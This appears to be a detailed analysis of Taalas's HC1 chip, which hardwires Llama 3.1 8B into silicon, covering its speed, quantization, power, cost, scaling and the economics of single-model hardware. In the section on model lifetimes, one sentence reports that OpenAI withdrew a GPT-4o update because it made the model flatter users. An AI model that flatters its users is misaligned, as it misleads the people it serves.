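Visitors to the demo can roughly judge its speed without a readout. A 1,000-token answer takes more than four seconds at the H200's speed, half a second at Cerebras's and 0.06 seconds at HC1's. Willison (2026) planned to include a video of the demo in *Taalas serves Llama 3.1 8B at 17,000 tokens/second* but left it out because it would have looked like a screenshot. This is good evidence that HC1 is far faster than a GPU working for one user, but weaker evidence of its lead over Cerebras, because the internet connection can easily add more delay than the chip does.

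The typical readings are also 6 to 8% below the laboratory figure, even though the testers' prompts were much shorter than 1,000 tokens, so the chip had less earlier text to process. Taalas has not explained the difference. A public service has overheads that a laboratory test can avoid, and these may explain the whole gap. The reading of almost 20,000 for "2+2" means little because the answer is only a few tokens long.

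Developers can apply to Taalas for direct access to the chip, which would let them test its speed properly, using long answers and their own timing. In February, heise online found no third-party measurements. In August, Futurum's *AMD Acquires Taalas to Advance AI Workload Optimization* (2026) still described the 17,000 tokens per second and the 200 watts as company figures that had not been independently validated.

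### Fewer bits, worse answers

HC1 stores its weights in 3 and 6 bits. Taalas's caption doesn't give the precision of the GPUs' weights, but it was probably 16 bits. With 16-bit weights, an H200 can write at most just under 300 tokens per second in a test of this length, so its 233 would be 79% of the limit, which is normal for a real system. With 8-bit weights, the limit would be about 585, and 233 would be a poor result. The B200's 353 is also a normal share of its 16-bit limit, at 71%.

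If so, part of HC1's lead comes from having less data to process, and a GPU could get some of the same benefit. The B200 has circuits for 4-bit arithmetic. With 4-bit weights, Llama 3.1 8B takes up about 4 gigabytes, and the B200's limit for one user rises to about 1,900 tokens per second. At 71% of that limit, it would generate about 1,350, and HC1's lead would shrink from 48 times to 13. This probably overestimates the GPU's speed, because some of the delays in each layer don't shrink with the weights. Even at the full 1,900, the B200 would be only a ninth as fast as HC1. Speculative decoding, or splitting the model across several GPUs, could narrow the gap further, but at least the first might speed up HC1 too.

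The low precision also reduces HC1's quality somewhat. Bajic wrote at the launch that the aggressive quantization "introduces some quality degradations relative to GPU benchmarks". He said Taalas made its own 3-bit format because low-precision formats were not yet standardized when it began the design, and that the next generation, HC2, addresses the problem by using a standard 4-bit format.

*Taalas HC1*, an article in The Kaitchup newsletter, was written by a contractor who worked for Taalas on evaluation, quantization and fine-tuning. It calls 3 to 6 bits very aggressive for Llama 3.1 and says that this "clearly impacts model quality" in the first chip. It also says that the priority was to prove the whole process works, and that better quantization is the easy part. A contractor has some reason to be optimistic about the next version but little reason to exaggerate this one's faults.

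Neither Bajic nor The Kaitchup gives a benchmark score for HC1's version of Llama, so we can't tell whether it is slightly worse than the original or only as good as a much smaller model, which would itself run faster on a GPU. A simple test would be to run the same few thousand benchmark questions on HC1 and the 16-bit model. The mistakes in the demo don't show how much quality was lost, because Llama 3.1 8B makes plenty of mistakes even at full precision.

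MLPerf, the industry's standard benchmark for AI hardware, sets an accuracy target for each model, and Nvidia reports that all its Llama entries on Blackwell GPUs used its own 4-bit format and met the targets. It is therefore reasonable to compare HC1 with a B200 using 4-bit weights, and the B200 may well give better answers.

Speed can make up for some of the lost quality. The Kaitchup suggests having the model write several answers and keeping the best, or letting a reasoning model think for longer. In the time an H200 takes to write one answer for one user, HC1 could write 73. Picking the best one requires a way to judge the answers, which is easy for code that can be tested and much harder for an essay.

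A speed comparison on Llama 3.1 8B is of limited use to a customer who would rather have a newer model. Llama 3.1 came out in July 2024, 19 months before Taalas showed the chip and 28 months before AMD completed the purchase. heise online points out that a quantized version runs even on a Raspberry Pi 5, a hobbyist's computer, though very slowly. The owner of a B200 can replace Llama with a newer small model in minutes.

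### One user or hundreds

All the speeds so far are for a single user. Nvidia has also published total speeds for GPUs running full batches, using the same model and test lengths as Taalas. In the performance guide for TensorRT-LLM, its inference software, Nvidia lists 17,538 tokens per second for one H200 with 8-bit weights and 31,948 for one B200 with 4-bit weights. By total speed, the H200 is 3% faster than HC1, and the B200 is almost twice as fast as HC1.

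The H200's processor is also nearly the same size as HC1, at 814 square millimeters against 815, so with a full batch the two chips get about the same output from the same area of silicon. HC1's result is still respectable because it uses an older manufacturing process and no HBM, but it is far from a 73-fold advantage.

A B200 produces more tokens in total when each user gets them more slowly. SemiAnalysis measured this tradeoff using Llama 3.3 70B, a model about nine times as large as HC1's. The GPU produced 5,994 tokens per second in total when each user got 45, and 2,352 when each user got 108. The measurements end at 138 per user. The Next Platform notes that HC1 doesn't need to batch requests to be efficient, so its owner doesn't have to slow down each user's answers to lower their cost.

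In MLPerf's "interactive" test, Nvidia's best result for Llama 3.1 8B was 15,284 tokens per second per GPU, enough for about 460 users to get at least 33 tokens per second each. If 460 people asked for a 1,000-token answer at the same moment, the GPU would write all the answers side by side and finish them after about 30 seconds. HC1 could take the requests one at a time, finishing the first in 0.06 seconds and the last after 27, not counting the time it needs to read the prompts, which Taalas has not published. On average, people would wait about half as long for a complete answer from HC1 as from the GPU.

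But the last person in HC1's queue would wait 27 seconds for an answer to begin, whereas the MLPerf test requires the GPU to begin within half a second. HC1 could not shorten the wait by writing a few tokens for each person in turn, because it would have to keep all 460 conversations in its SRAM, which has room for perhaps 7,000 tokens at 16 bits per number. In practice, requests are spread out, and HC1 would finish most of them before a queue formed.

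HC1's total speed across all users might also be higher than its speed for one user. Each token has to pass through Llama's 32 layers in order, so if every layer has its own circuits, most of the chip is idle when it serves one person, and the idle layers could process other people's tokens. If the layers share circuits, there is little idle hardware to use. Taalas has published only the speed per user, so the comparison with a batched GPU uses the lowest total HC1 could have.

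### Power

Bajic gives a figure of 200 watts per card, while The Kaitchup gives about 250, which equals the server's 2,500 watts divided by its ten cards. Both can be right, because ten cards at 200 watts draw 2,000 watts, and the server's two conventional processors, fans and power supplies would use the other 500.

Dividing a chip's power by its speed gives the energy it needs per token. Nvidia rates the H200 at up to 700 watts and the B200 at up to 1,000. The table uses these ratings and Bajic's figure of 200 watts, so its energy figures are estimates.

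| Chip | Power | Energy per token, one user | Energy per token, full batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| HC1 | 200 W | 0.012 joules | total throughput not published |
| H200 | 700 W | 3.0 joules | 0.040 joules |
| B200 | 1,000 W | 2.8 joules | 0.031 joules |

When serving one user, HC1 uses about 250 times less energy per token than the H200 and 240 times less than the B200. Those ratios are somewhat too high, because a GPU that spends most of its time waiting for memory doesn't draw its full rated power. Even if the GPUs drew only half their rated power, they would still use more than 100 times as much energy per token as HC1.

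Against GPUs with full batches, HC1's advantage per watt falls to 3.4 times over the H200 and 2.7 times over the B200. Counting the power used by whole servers raises those figures to 4.9 and 3.8 times, with Nvidia's own eight-GPU servers rated at about 10.2 kilowatts for H200s and 14.3 kilowatts for B200s. That lead would still reduce a data center's electricity bill, but it is much smaller than the single-user figures suggest.

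At launch, Bajic claimed that HC1 consumes "10X less power" but did not say what he was comparing it with. SiliconANGLE reported that it uses one-tenth the power of an H200, but an HC1 card uses 200 watts, more than a quarter of the H200's 700. Cerebras's wafer-sized chip doesn't fit the claim either, since heise online puts its power use at 15 kilowatts, 75 times that of an HC1 card.

The claim does fit a comparison of racks. Taalas says that racks with its hardware draw 12 to 15 kilowatts and GPU racks draw 120 to 600, according to Electronics For You. The lower ends of those ranges differ by a factor of ten. But a GPU rack also generates more tokens. A 12- to 15-kilowatt rack can power five or six HC1 servers, which together generate 850,000 to 1 million tokens per second. A 120-kilowatt Nvidia rack holds 72 Blackwell GPUs, which would generate 2.3 million tokens per second at the B200's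 batched rate. Per watt, Taalas's rack would generate about 3.5 times as many tokens.

### The build cost

Bajic also wrote that HC1 costs "20X less to build", again without naming the other product. The sentence begins by comparing HC1's speed with "the current state of the art", which in the chart is Cerebras, and Werner takes the cost claim the same way, but heise online understood it as a comparison with GPUs. The claim would be much more impressive if it referred to a GPU with a processor the same size as HC1. Cerebras uses about 57 times as much silicon per chip as Taalas does, so it would be surprising if HC1 were not at least 20 times cheaper to build than a Cerebras chip.

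Taalas has published no costs for either side of the comparison, but dust42, a commenter on Hacker News, estimates that silicon made on TSMC's 6-nanometer process costs about $0.20 per square millimeter. At that price, the silicon for HC1 would cost about $160. The real cost is higher because some chips on each wafer are defective, especially when the chips are this large, and because Taalas also has to pay for packaging, testing and the card. Twenty times $160 is $3,200. A GPU with several stacks of HBM and the packaging to connect them could plausibly cost that much to build, so the twentyfold claim is believable even if the comparison is with a GPU. The claim covers only the cost of making each chip, not the design work or the masks for each new model.

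Cost per token is a more useful comparison for a buyer, though the result again depends on which rival HC1 is compared with. The Kaitchup concludes that HC1 is 13 times cheaper than Cerebras, at about $0.0075 per million tokens against $0.10. But the Cerebras figure is the price it charged customers, which includes profit, while the HC1 figure is presumably an estimate of cost, because Taalas had not announced a price.

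SemiAnalysis calculates that a B200 running at 5,994 tokens per second costs $0.08 per million tokens, which implies that the GPU costs about $1.73 per hour to run. At the 31,948 tokens per second that Nvidia reports for Llama 3.1 8B, the same hourly cost works out to $0.015 per million tokens. HC1 would cost half as much per token as a fully batched B200 if The Kaitchup's estimate is correct and customers keep both chips busy around the clock.

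## Can the method hold larger models?

HC1 is already about as big as a chip can get. Today's chip-printing machines expose at most 858 square millimeters at a time (26 by 33 millimeters), and HC1 takes up 815 square millimeters to hold 8 billion weights. The next generation of machines, known as High-NA, will halve the maximum area, as The Next Platform points out. To hold a bigger model, Taalas has to pack the weights more tightly or use several chips, and it plans to do both.

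Taalas's second-generation chip, HC2, is supposed to hold up to 20 billion weights, two and a half times as many as HC1. At 4 bits each, those weights would take up 80 billion bits, compared with between 24 and 48 billion for HC1's mix of 3-bit and 6-bit weights. Ordinary mask ROM uses one transistor per bit, so it would need 80 billion transistors, and HC1 has only 53 billion in total. HC2 therefore needs a denser manufacturing process, a ROM cell that stores several bits, or both. The single-transistor cell that Bajic describes would need only 20 billion transistors, one per weight.

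HC2 also replaces Taalas's own 3-bit format with standard 4-bit floating-point numbers. In the usual version, a weight can be 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 or 6, positive or negative, and each group of 16 or 32 weights shares a scaling factor. OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b with most of its weights in this format, so Taalas could copy those weights into metal without further rounding. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, released its R1 reasoning model mostly in 8 bits, so R1 would lose some precision. But SemiAnalysis' *GB200 NVL72 vs B200 on DeepSeek R1 670B* shows that a 4-bit version already runs on Nvidia's GPUs.

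### Splitting a model across chips

For models that are too big for one chip, Taalas plans to use pipeline parallelism, which divides a model by layers. The first chip holds the first few layers, the second chip holds the next few, and so on. A token's list of numbers passes through each chip in turn. The last chip produces scores for the possible next tokens, the software picks one, and the first chip starts processing it.

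Little data has to cross between chips. In DeepSeek R1, the list passed between them for each token has 7,168 numbers, or about 14 kilobytes at 16 bits each. Even at 12,000 tokens per second, generating one user's answer would send only about 170 megabytes per second over each link, less than 1% of what a modern PCI Express slot can carry. Taalas can therefore connect its cards through an ordinary server instead of the special high-speed links that GPUs use.

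The number of chips is the number of weights divided by each chip's capacity, rounded up:

| Model | Weights | HC1 chips | HC2 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8 billion | 1 | 1 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 70 billion | 9 | 4 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 671 billion | 84 | 34 |
| A model with a trillion weights | 1,000 billion | 125 | 50 |
| Kimi K3, a Chinese open model | 2,800 billion | 350 | 140 |

凤凰网's *AMD出手收购Taalas* (2026), a Chinese news report on the purchase, also gives a count of 50 chips for a trillion weights. Kharya told The Next Platform that even models with "trillions of parameters" would need only a "few tens of chips". That estimate is about right for one trillion, but too low for the largest open models.

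Adding chips makes room for a bigger model but doesn't speed up one user's answer, because each token still has to go through every layer in order. While one chip works on that user's token, the others can work on other users' tokens. A chain of 50 chips therefore needs at least 50 conversations in progress to keep every chip busy.

Each chip in the chain also holds different weights, so each needs its own version of the two custom metal layers. A 50-chip system therefore needs 50 chip designs on a common base, with about 100 custom masks. Two designs can't share a mask because a chip of HC1's size fills the whole exposure area. A standard wafer has room for roughly 60 of these chips, so the smallest sensible production run, one wafer of each design, would make about 60 copies of the system before defects. The operator would also need spares of all 50 types, since one failed card stops the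 chain.

### Weights that sit idle

Most of the largest open models are mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each token. In most of R1's 61 layers, a router picks eight of 256 small sub-networks, or experts, for each token. Each of these layers also has one expert that every token uses. DeepSeek V3, which has the same structure as R1, uses 37 billion of its 671 billion weights per token, according to Aleph Alpha's *DeepSeek Inference Theoretical Model* (2025).

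Taalas has to build all 671 billion weights into silicon, although about 94% of them are unused for any given token. A reader argues in a comment on the Sentinel blog that this loses the main benefit of the design, because a hardwired chip can't swap experts in and out of memory. That objection is fair for someone running a big model on a small computer, but data centers usually keep all the experts in GPU memory anyway. They benefit because each token requires less reading and less arithmetic. Using all 671 billion weights for every token would take 18 times as much arithmetic. A Taalas chip would keep most of that benefit, because it could skip the ROM that holds the unused experts.

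The main problem is the cost of the chip area. HBM is expensive, but an operator can reuse it for next year's model, whereas an idle expert in ROM takes up processor silicon that can't be reused. A dense model uses all its weights for every token, so it gets more work out of the same area.

Hardwiring does avoid two problems that these models cause on GPUs. The first is that batching works less well, because different users' tokens need different experts and a GPU has to read more of the model as the batch grows. Aleph Alpha finds that with large batches a GPU may have to load nearly all 671 billion weights at each step. The second is communication. Operators spread the experts over many GPUs, which have to exchange data twice in every mixture-of-experts layer, or about 120 times per token for R1. SemiAnalysis finds that this traffic limits speed to roughly 75 to 175 tokens per second per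 user. If Taalas fits a whole layer on one chip, routing among the layer's 256 experts happens entirely on that chip.

### The DeepSeek R1 figure

When Taalas introduced HC1, it also gave a speed for R1 of about 12,000 tokens per second per user on 30 chips. Zuhair's *This New AI Chipmaker, Taalas, Hard-Wires AI Models Into Silicon* reported this as already achieved, but The Kaitchup, whose author worked for Taalas as a contractor, labels it "Simulation".

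The Kaitchup is almost certainly right. Thirty HC1 chips hold 240 billion weights, just over a third of R1's 671 billion. Fitting all of R1 on 30 chips would take 22.4 billion weights per chip. Only HC2 could come close to that, and in February 2026 HC2 was still a plan. Taalas was also not yet offering multi-card operation, which Kharya and Bajic told The Next Platform would come later in the year.

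Even for HC2, 22.4 billion weights per chip is above the announced maximum of 20 billion. R1's structure may explain the difference. Its first three layers are small and have no experts. The other 58 have about 11.5 billion weights each. At two layers per chip, or 23 billion weights, those 58 would take 29 chips, and a thirtieth would have plenty of room for the three small layers and the tables that convert between tokens and numbers. This matches Taalas's count, though the company has not confirmed the layout. If HC2 does stop at 20 billion, Taalas would have to split some layers between chips and use at least 34 chips. The Next Platform guessed about 35.

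To run R1 at 12,000 tokens per second, HC2 would have to work through its weights more than three times as fast as HC1, even if moving data between chips took no time. That rate leaves 83 microseconds for each token to get through the whole chain of chips. HC1 needs 59 microseconds to get through Llama's 8 billion weights, and R1 uses 37 billion per token. If each of the 30 transfers took one microsecond, which is reasonable for PCI Express, they would take up 30 of the 83 microseconds, and HC2 would have to be five times as fast as HC1.

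That is a big improvement for one generation, but several things could make it possible. Bajic promises "even faster execution" from HC2. A chip with two layers may also be able to use more of its circuits for each layer than HC1, which has 32. R1 also comes with a small extra module that predicts an additional token, which allows speculative decoding. Taalas has not published the simulation's assumptions, so outsiders can't tell which of these it relies on, or how long the conversations were.

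If HC2 reached its simulated speed, it would be far ahead of anything else. OpenAI's inference chip, Jalapeño, runs R1 at over 700 tokens per second for a single user, according to SemiAnalysis, which used OpenAI's numbers. Taalas's simulated speed is 17 times that. Even if the simulation overstated the speed by a factor of five, HC2 would be more than three times as fast as Jalapeño.

The simulation also gives a cost of 7.6 cents per million tokens, ten times the estimate for Llama on HC1. If an HC2 chip costs as much per hour as an HC1, then 30 of them serving one person at 12,000 tokens per second would cost 42 times as much per token as HC1. The 7.6-cent figure therefore seems to be based on about four users at a time, or on cheaper chips. A full pipeline of 30 users would lower the cost much further, if the chips had room for 30 conversations.

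### Room for the conversation

The KV cache has to go in SRAM, which is much less dense than the ROM that holds the weights. Each token of Llama 3.1 8B's cache takes up 128 KiB at 16 bits per number, or 64 KiB at 8 bits. (A KiB is 1,024 bytes, and a MiB is 1,024 KiB.) Taalas's speed test fits within 2,048 tokens, which need 128 MiB at 8 bits. In SRAM, that takes 6.4 billion transistors, or 12% of HC1's total. The cache grows in direct proportion to the number of tokens:

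| Tokens stored | Cache at 16 bits | Cache at 8 bits | SRAM transistors at 8 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,048 | 256 MiB | 128 MiB | 6.4 billion |
| 8,192 | 1 GiB | 512 MiB | 26 billion |
| 32,768 | 4 GiB | 2 GiB | 103 billion |
| 131,072 | 16 GiB | 8 GiB | 412 billion |

The third row already needs almost twice as many transistors as the whole chip has. Those 32,768 tokens could be one long document or 16 users with 2,048 tokens each. HC1 has at most 940 megabytes of SRAM, enough for at most about 14,000 tokens at 8 bits, or seven conversations as long as the one in Taalas's test.

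This is a problem for the customers who would benefit most from the speed. AnySilicon's *AMD to Acquire Taalas, Adding Model-Specific Silicon to Its AI Inference Strategy* (2026) gives the example of an AI agent that writes 25,000 tokens in a row, which takes 125 seconds at 200 tokens per second and about two seconds at 12,000. With Llama 3.1 8B, the cache for 25,000 tokens is 1.6 gigabytes at 8 bits, so HC1 could not hold all of it and would have to drop or summarize the earlier parts of the agent's work.

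R1 is much better suited to a small memory, even though it has 84 times as many weights. It compresses the keys and values of each token into 576 numbers per layer, or about 35 kilobytes over all 61 layers at 8 bits. Each chip in the chain also stores only the cache for its own layers. With two layers per chip, the 25,000-token agent would use 29 megabytes of SRAM on each chip. A conversation of 131,072 tokens would need about 150 megabytes per chip, slightly more than Taalas's short Llama test needs on HC1.

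A 30-chip system with 150 megabytes of cache on each chip could serve one person with a very long document, or 30 people with about 4,400 tokens each. Serving 30 agents with 25,000 tokens each would require about 860 megabytes per chip. Taalas has not published the size of HC2's SRAM. More SRAM leaves less room on each chip for weights, so a system that handles long conversations well would need more chips for the same model.

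Long conversations would also slow R1 down, because using its compressed cache takes a lot of arithmetic for each earlier token. Based on R1's published dimensions, this exceeds the arithmetic for the weights once a conversation passes roughly 4,400 tokens, and at 25,000 tokens it is almost six times as much. Hardwiring the weights doesn't speed up this work, which runs on ordinary digital circuits. Even if HC2 reaches 12,000 tokens per second in a short test, an agent late in a long task would probably get much less.

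### The roadmap and what has appeared

In February 2026, Bajic announced two more models. The first was a "mid-sized reasoning LLM" on the HC1 platform, which he expected in Taalas's labs that spring and in its online service shortly afterward. The second, on HC2, was a frontier model, meaning one close to the best available. He planned to deploy it in winter.

The Next Platform gave a different version on the same day, with a 20-billion-weight Llama 3.1 model on one chip by summer and a frontier model, perhaps Llama or DeepSeek, across several cards by the end of the year. Meta released Llama 3.1 only with 8, 70 and 405 billion weights, so the article may have mixed up the reasoning model with HC2's capacity. 凤凰网 also gave summer as the date for HC2. Taalas may have expected the first HC2 chips in summer and a working service in winter, which would fit both dates.

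Neither model appears to have come out by early December 2026. When AMD announced the purchase in August, Slashdot's *AMD Buys AI Chip Startup Taalas* reported that Taalas's chip ran only the small Llama and that chips for larger models were still in development. AnySilicon called HC1 a technology demonstrator rather than a production chip, and SiliconANGLE described HC2's 20 billion weights as a target. In mid-October, Nexithon Technologies was still using HC1's Llama results to explain what AMD had bought.

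The frontier model isn't late yet, since winter lasts until March. The reasoning model is about half a year behind, unless Taalas finished it and kept it private. The Kaitchup had said that this second model would show that the method works with larger and newer models. HC1 holds only 8 billion weights, so anything much larger would have to run on several cards, and the reasoning model would have been the first public test of such a chain. It would also have tested the claim that Taalas can turn a new model into hardware in two months.

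Futurum does not assume that the HC1 line will continue in its current form. It thinks AMD is more likely to have Taalas's engineers adapt chips to particular customers' workloads. In that case, the two models might never appear as Taalas products, even if the technology works.

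## Is a chip that runs only one model worth buying?

Most critics of Taalas accept that its chip is fast but doubt that anyone will still want the model by the time the chip has paid for itself. New models now arrive almost monthly, according to The Next Web, which quotes The Register's warning to buyers: "You better really love that model." *Position* (2026), a paper on the energy that AI uses, puts the release cycle at three to six months. Techzine's *Why etching LLMs into silicon won’t remove the biggest bottleneck* contrasts the short life of a generation of models with the many months, and often years, that a new chip takes. The analyst at xpu.pub concludes that, for most purposes, the gains from wiring a model into hardware aren't worth the risk that it becomes obsolete.

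Even if Taalas needs only two months to make cards for a new model, those cards may soon be out of date. Suppose a lab releases a model in January and a better one in July. The Taalas cards for the first model arrive in March, so GPUs have to run it until then, and four months later customers start asking for the July model. A GPU owner can load that model on the day it comes out, but a Taalas owner has to wait until September for new cards. GPUs also get cheaper to use as models improve. If the July model is half the size and just as good, each answer costs the GPU owner roughly half as much, while the hardwired chip's costs stay the same.

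Another problem is that a flaw found after manufacture is permanent, whereas the operator of a GPU can load corrected weights within minutes. *Ankhdjet* describes two kinds of error that its author caught in a fixed-weight design before manufacture. The design had three short circuits that the standard checks on the finished layout could not detect. And when he tried to recreate the compressed weights of a Microsoft model from its full-precision version, 32 million of them, or 1.5%, differed from the ones Microsoft had released.

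The next model may also have a different structure. *Hardware Acceleration for Neural Networks* (2025), a survey, warns that long design cycles and high upfront costs make specialized chips risky when architectures change quickly. Etched, a startup whose Sohu chip runs only transformers (the type of model behind ChatGPT), conceded that its chips would be "useless" if another architecture took over. Sohu can switch from one transformer to another, but a finished Taalas chip can't, and even the base design suits only models whose dimensions its attention units can handle.

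Unsold stock is another risk. Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans* (2025) reports that when critics asked how long GPUs remain useful, an Nvidia spokesperson pointed to the secondary market, where other data centers buy old chips for inference and scientific computing. A used Taalas card, however, is worth something only to a buyer who wants the same model. Large orders would increase this risk, and The Next Platform suggests that customers might order from a few hundred thousand to a few million chips. But 300,000 HC1 cards could generate about 160,000 trillion tokens a year. Google said in May 2025 that all its products together were processing about 480 trillion a month, or less than 6,000 trillion a year. Such large orders would therefore make sense only for models that each need dozens of chips.

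Harold writes in *AMD buys Taalas and a very different idea about AI inference* that, as an independent company, Taalas had to pick the right model, get the chip made, find enough customers and hope the model still mattered when the chips arrived.

### What an adapter can change

The model on the chip isn't completely frozen, because HC1 supports LoRA adapters, which are small sets of extra weights kept in SRAM. A developer trains an adapter on examples of the desired behavior. Lilly's description of the chip as having "zero flexibility" is therefore slightly overstated. *TOM* (2026), a proposal for another chip with weights in ROM, calls LoRA a conceptually ideal partner for such hardware because it leaves the original weights unchanged.

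Zhang and colleagues tested how small the adapters for a ROM-based chip could be. They added rank-16 adapters to different parts of Falcon3-7B, a model slightly smaller than HC1's Llama, and measured how well it answered questions about a text. With adapters on only three of the grids in each layer, the model did nearly as well as with full adaptation, and the adapters added 0.22% to its weights. They also found 6 bits per adapter weight were enough.

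An adapter of that relative size for Llama 3.1 8B would have about 18 million numbers and take up 13 megabytes. HC1 needs the same amount of SRAM to store about 200 tokens of conversation at 8 bits, so it could keep adapters for several customers at once. Using an adapter may slow the chip somewhat. *TOM* describes running the original weights and the adapter one after the other on the same arithmetic circuits, which saves space but adds time to every token. Taalas has not published HC1's speed with an adapter.

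An adapter's small size also limits what it can change. In a rank-16 adapter, grid *A* reduces the 4,096 incoming numbers to 16, and grid *B* expands those 16 back to 4,096, so the correction depends on only 16 combinations of the input. That is often enough to teach a model a tone, a format or a specialized task, but training a better model changes the weights in far more ways. A higher rank allows bigger changes but takes more memory. At rank 2,048, *A* and *B* together have as many numbers as a 4,096-by-4,096 grid, and HC1's SRAM could not hold them for the whole model.

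An adapter can't add layers to the model or change how its attention works, so a 2024 model keeps its 2024 architecture. People usually give an old model new facts by putting them in the prompt, but HC1 has little room for long prompts. An adapter might teach the model to refuse a dangerous request, but it can't repair a hardware defect such as a short circuit.

Wang and colleagues justify putting a model in ROM by describing the base model as "stable and converged". Its weights do stop changing when training ends, but customers may prefer a different model six months later, and adapters don't help much with that.

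### The price of a new version

When an adapter isn't enough, the buyer needs new chips. Taalas says these are cheap to design because only two metal layers change. Kharya told The Next Platform that training a model costs 100 times as much as getting a customized chip from Taalas "in reasonable volumes". He gave no dollar figure, and it is unclear whether his comparison includes the price of the chips.

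Liu and colleagues published enough detail to check this. They estimate that the first version of their 16-chip system would cost $184 million to design and prepare for manufacture, and that a version with new weights would cost $44.3 million. About $37 million of that is for masks, with about 10 new ones for each of the 16 chips, or roughly $230,000 per mask. At that price, the two masks for a new HC1 model would cost less than half a million dollars, and probably less than that because HC1 uses an older manufacturing process. Engineering and testing would be extra.

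The hundredfold claim is wrong for Llama 3.1 8B but plausible for the most expensive models. Meta reports that training Llama 3.1 8B took 1.46 million GPU-hours, which would cost about $3 million at $2 per hour. One percent of that is $30,000, not enough for a single mask. A model with a trillion weights would need 50 HC2 chips and therefore 100 custom masks, which would cost about $23 million. That is 1% of $2.3 billion, and The Next Platform says training costs now run into the billions.

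Custom chips are worth buying only if cheaper or faster answers make up for their cost. Comparing that cost with the cost of training the model doesn't help a buyer decide, because the lab has to pay for training whether or not it orders the chips.

Liu and colleagues estimate that over three years, their system would produce 12.65 times as many tokens per dollar as a cluster of Nvidia H100s if the weights never changed, and 8.57 times as many with an update every year. Annual updates would reduce the advantage by about a third. If "annual" means two updates in three years, quarterly updates would mean 11, and by the same arithmetic the advantage would fall to about 3.5 times. All three ratios are probably too high because the speed comparison assumes a very slow H100, so how the advantage shrinks with each update is more informative than its size.

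A change in architecture would cost much more than a change in weights. If the base chip can't run the new model, the designers have to start again, and Liu and colleagues estimate that a first version costs four times as much as an update.

Some independent evidence suggests that changing only the weights' masks works. *Ankhdjet* put two different sets of weights through the same automated design process, changing nothing else, and both layouts passed the final checks. They are small test designs for a very old 130-nanometer process, and the first manufactured chips are due in 2027. Taalas hasn't yet shown a second model, so nobody outside the company has seen how long its process takes. Willison presumed that Taalas has "quite a long lead time" for new models because 4-bit weights have to wait for its next generation. But that generation also uses a new base chip, so the wait isn't good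 evidence of how long it takes to put a new model on an existing base chip.

The designs in *Exstill* keep the weights rewritable, so a new model release with the same architecture would not need a new chip. But these designs hold much smaller models.

### How long models stay in service

Old models stay in use for a while after new ones are released. In an interview summarized in TBPN Digest's *Taalas raises $169M to embed AI models directly into silicon* (2026), Bajic said the economics work if customers keep a model for about three months or longer. As evidence that they do, he said OpenAI's GPT-3.5 still had significant commercial use in February 2026, more than three years after ChatGPT launched with it. He also mentioned the complaints when OpenAI retired a later model, GPT-4o.

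GPT-4o only partly supports the case for a single-model chip. It lasted 21 months, seven times Bajic's minimum, from its release in May 2024 to its removal from ChatGPT in February 2026. But by the end, according to OpenAI, only 0.1% of users were choosing it on a given day. Complaints about its removal came from a small, devoted group, and a chip that costs millions to prepare needs a large volume of work. GPT-4o's weights also changed several times under the same name. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew one update within days because it made the model flatter its users. If that update had been built into chips, OpenAI would have had to scrap them or try to correct them with an adapter.

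Liu and colleagues also distinguish between the lifetime of a model and that of its weights. Their cost model assumes that a commercial model such as GPT-4 typically lasts three years, with new weights every year. A hardwired chip is tied to one set of weights, so a useful life of one year is a more realistic assumption than three.

Businesses whose software sends requests to a model through an API are probably better customers for a single-model chip than chatbot users are. They have often tested their product with one version of a model and would have to test it again if they switched. GPT-3.5's long life is consistent with this, but Bajic gave no figures for how much it is still used.

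The Next Platform argues that the time between major releases is getting longer, which would help Taalas. That was hard to reconcile with the release cycles that *Position* and The Next Web describe, and models have improved faster in 2026. Techzine expects progress to slow, partly because of legislation and because some in the industry want a slower pace. If that happens, each chip will have longer to earn back its cost, but buying one on that assumption would be unwise.

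### How many tokens pay for a chip

Harold calls the fundamental economic question how long a model must remain stable before it is worth turning into silicon. The answer depends on how much the chip saves on each token and how many tokens it writes. If preparing a model costs a fixed amount, the break-even point is

tokens needed = fixed cost ÷ saving per token

If each new model cost $10 million to prepare and the chip saved $0.05 per million tokens compared with the alternative, the buyer would need to generate 200 trillion tokens to break even. Running nonstop at 17,000 tokens per second, one HC1 generates 536 billion tokens a year, so breaking even in a year would take about 370 chips. Their combined output would equal about 550 million 1,000-token answers a day.

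Taalas has not published either input. The $10 million comes from Andreas Olofsson, chief executive of the chip company Zero ASIC, who said in remarks quoted on SemiWiki that sending a design to the factory might cost that much. He was talking about custom chips in general, so the figure may be too high for changing two layers. Bajic says Taalas spent $30 million on its entire first product, including the base design.

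The next table shows how many chips the buyer needs to break even, depending on how long the model stays in use and how much of the time the chips are busy. The fixed cost and saving are the same as before.

| Time in use | Busy all the time | Busy half the time | Busy a fifth of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1,490 | 2,980 | 7,460 |
| 6 months | 750 | 1,490 | 3,730 |
| 1 year | 370 | 750 | 1,870 |
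| 2 years | 190 | 370 | 930 |
| 3 years | 120 | 250 | 620 |

Bajic's three-month minimum is therefore possible, but only for a buyer with enough work for about 1,500 chips around the clock.

The table makes short-lived and idle chips look better than they are because it keeps the saving at five cents per million tokens. The saving shrinks when a card generates fewer tokens, because its purchase price is spread over fewer of them. Taalas has not announced a price, so this estimate assumes $1,000 per card. A card that is always busy for a year then adds 0.2 cents to the cost of a million tokens. One that is busy a fifth of the time for three months adds 3.7 cents, which is most of the saving. In that case, the table's figure of 7,460 chips rises to more than 25,000. An idle GPU costs money too, but its owner can use the spare time to run another model.

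The assumed saving matters just as much. The Kaitchup estimated that HC1 costs $0.0075 per million tokens and a fully batched B200 about $0.015, so the saving would be less than one cent. The buyer would then need 1,330 trillion tokens to break even, or about 2,500 chips running for a year. Compared with the $0.10 that Cerebras charged, the saving is more than nine cents, and 200 chips are enough. So a company that already keeps its GPUs full has little reason to switch, while one that pays extra for fast answers might save a lot.

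Some companies do have this much work. Google processed 480 trillion tokens a month in 2025, a rate that would reach the 200 trillion in less than two weeks, though those tokens were spread over many models and probably included prompts as well as answers. Futurum cites an AMD figure of 35 trillion tokens a month but doesn't say whose consumption it measures. At that rate, reaching 200 trillion would take almost six months, and a model with a tenth of the traffic would need almost five years.

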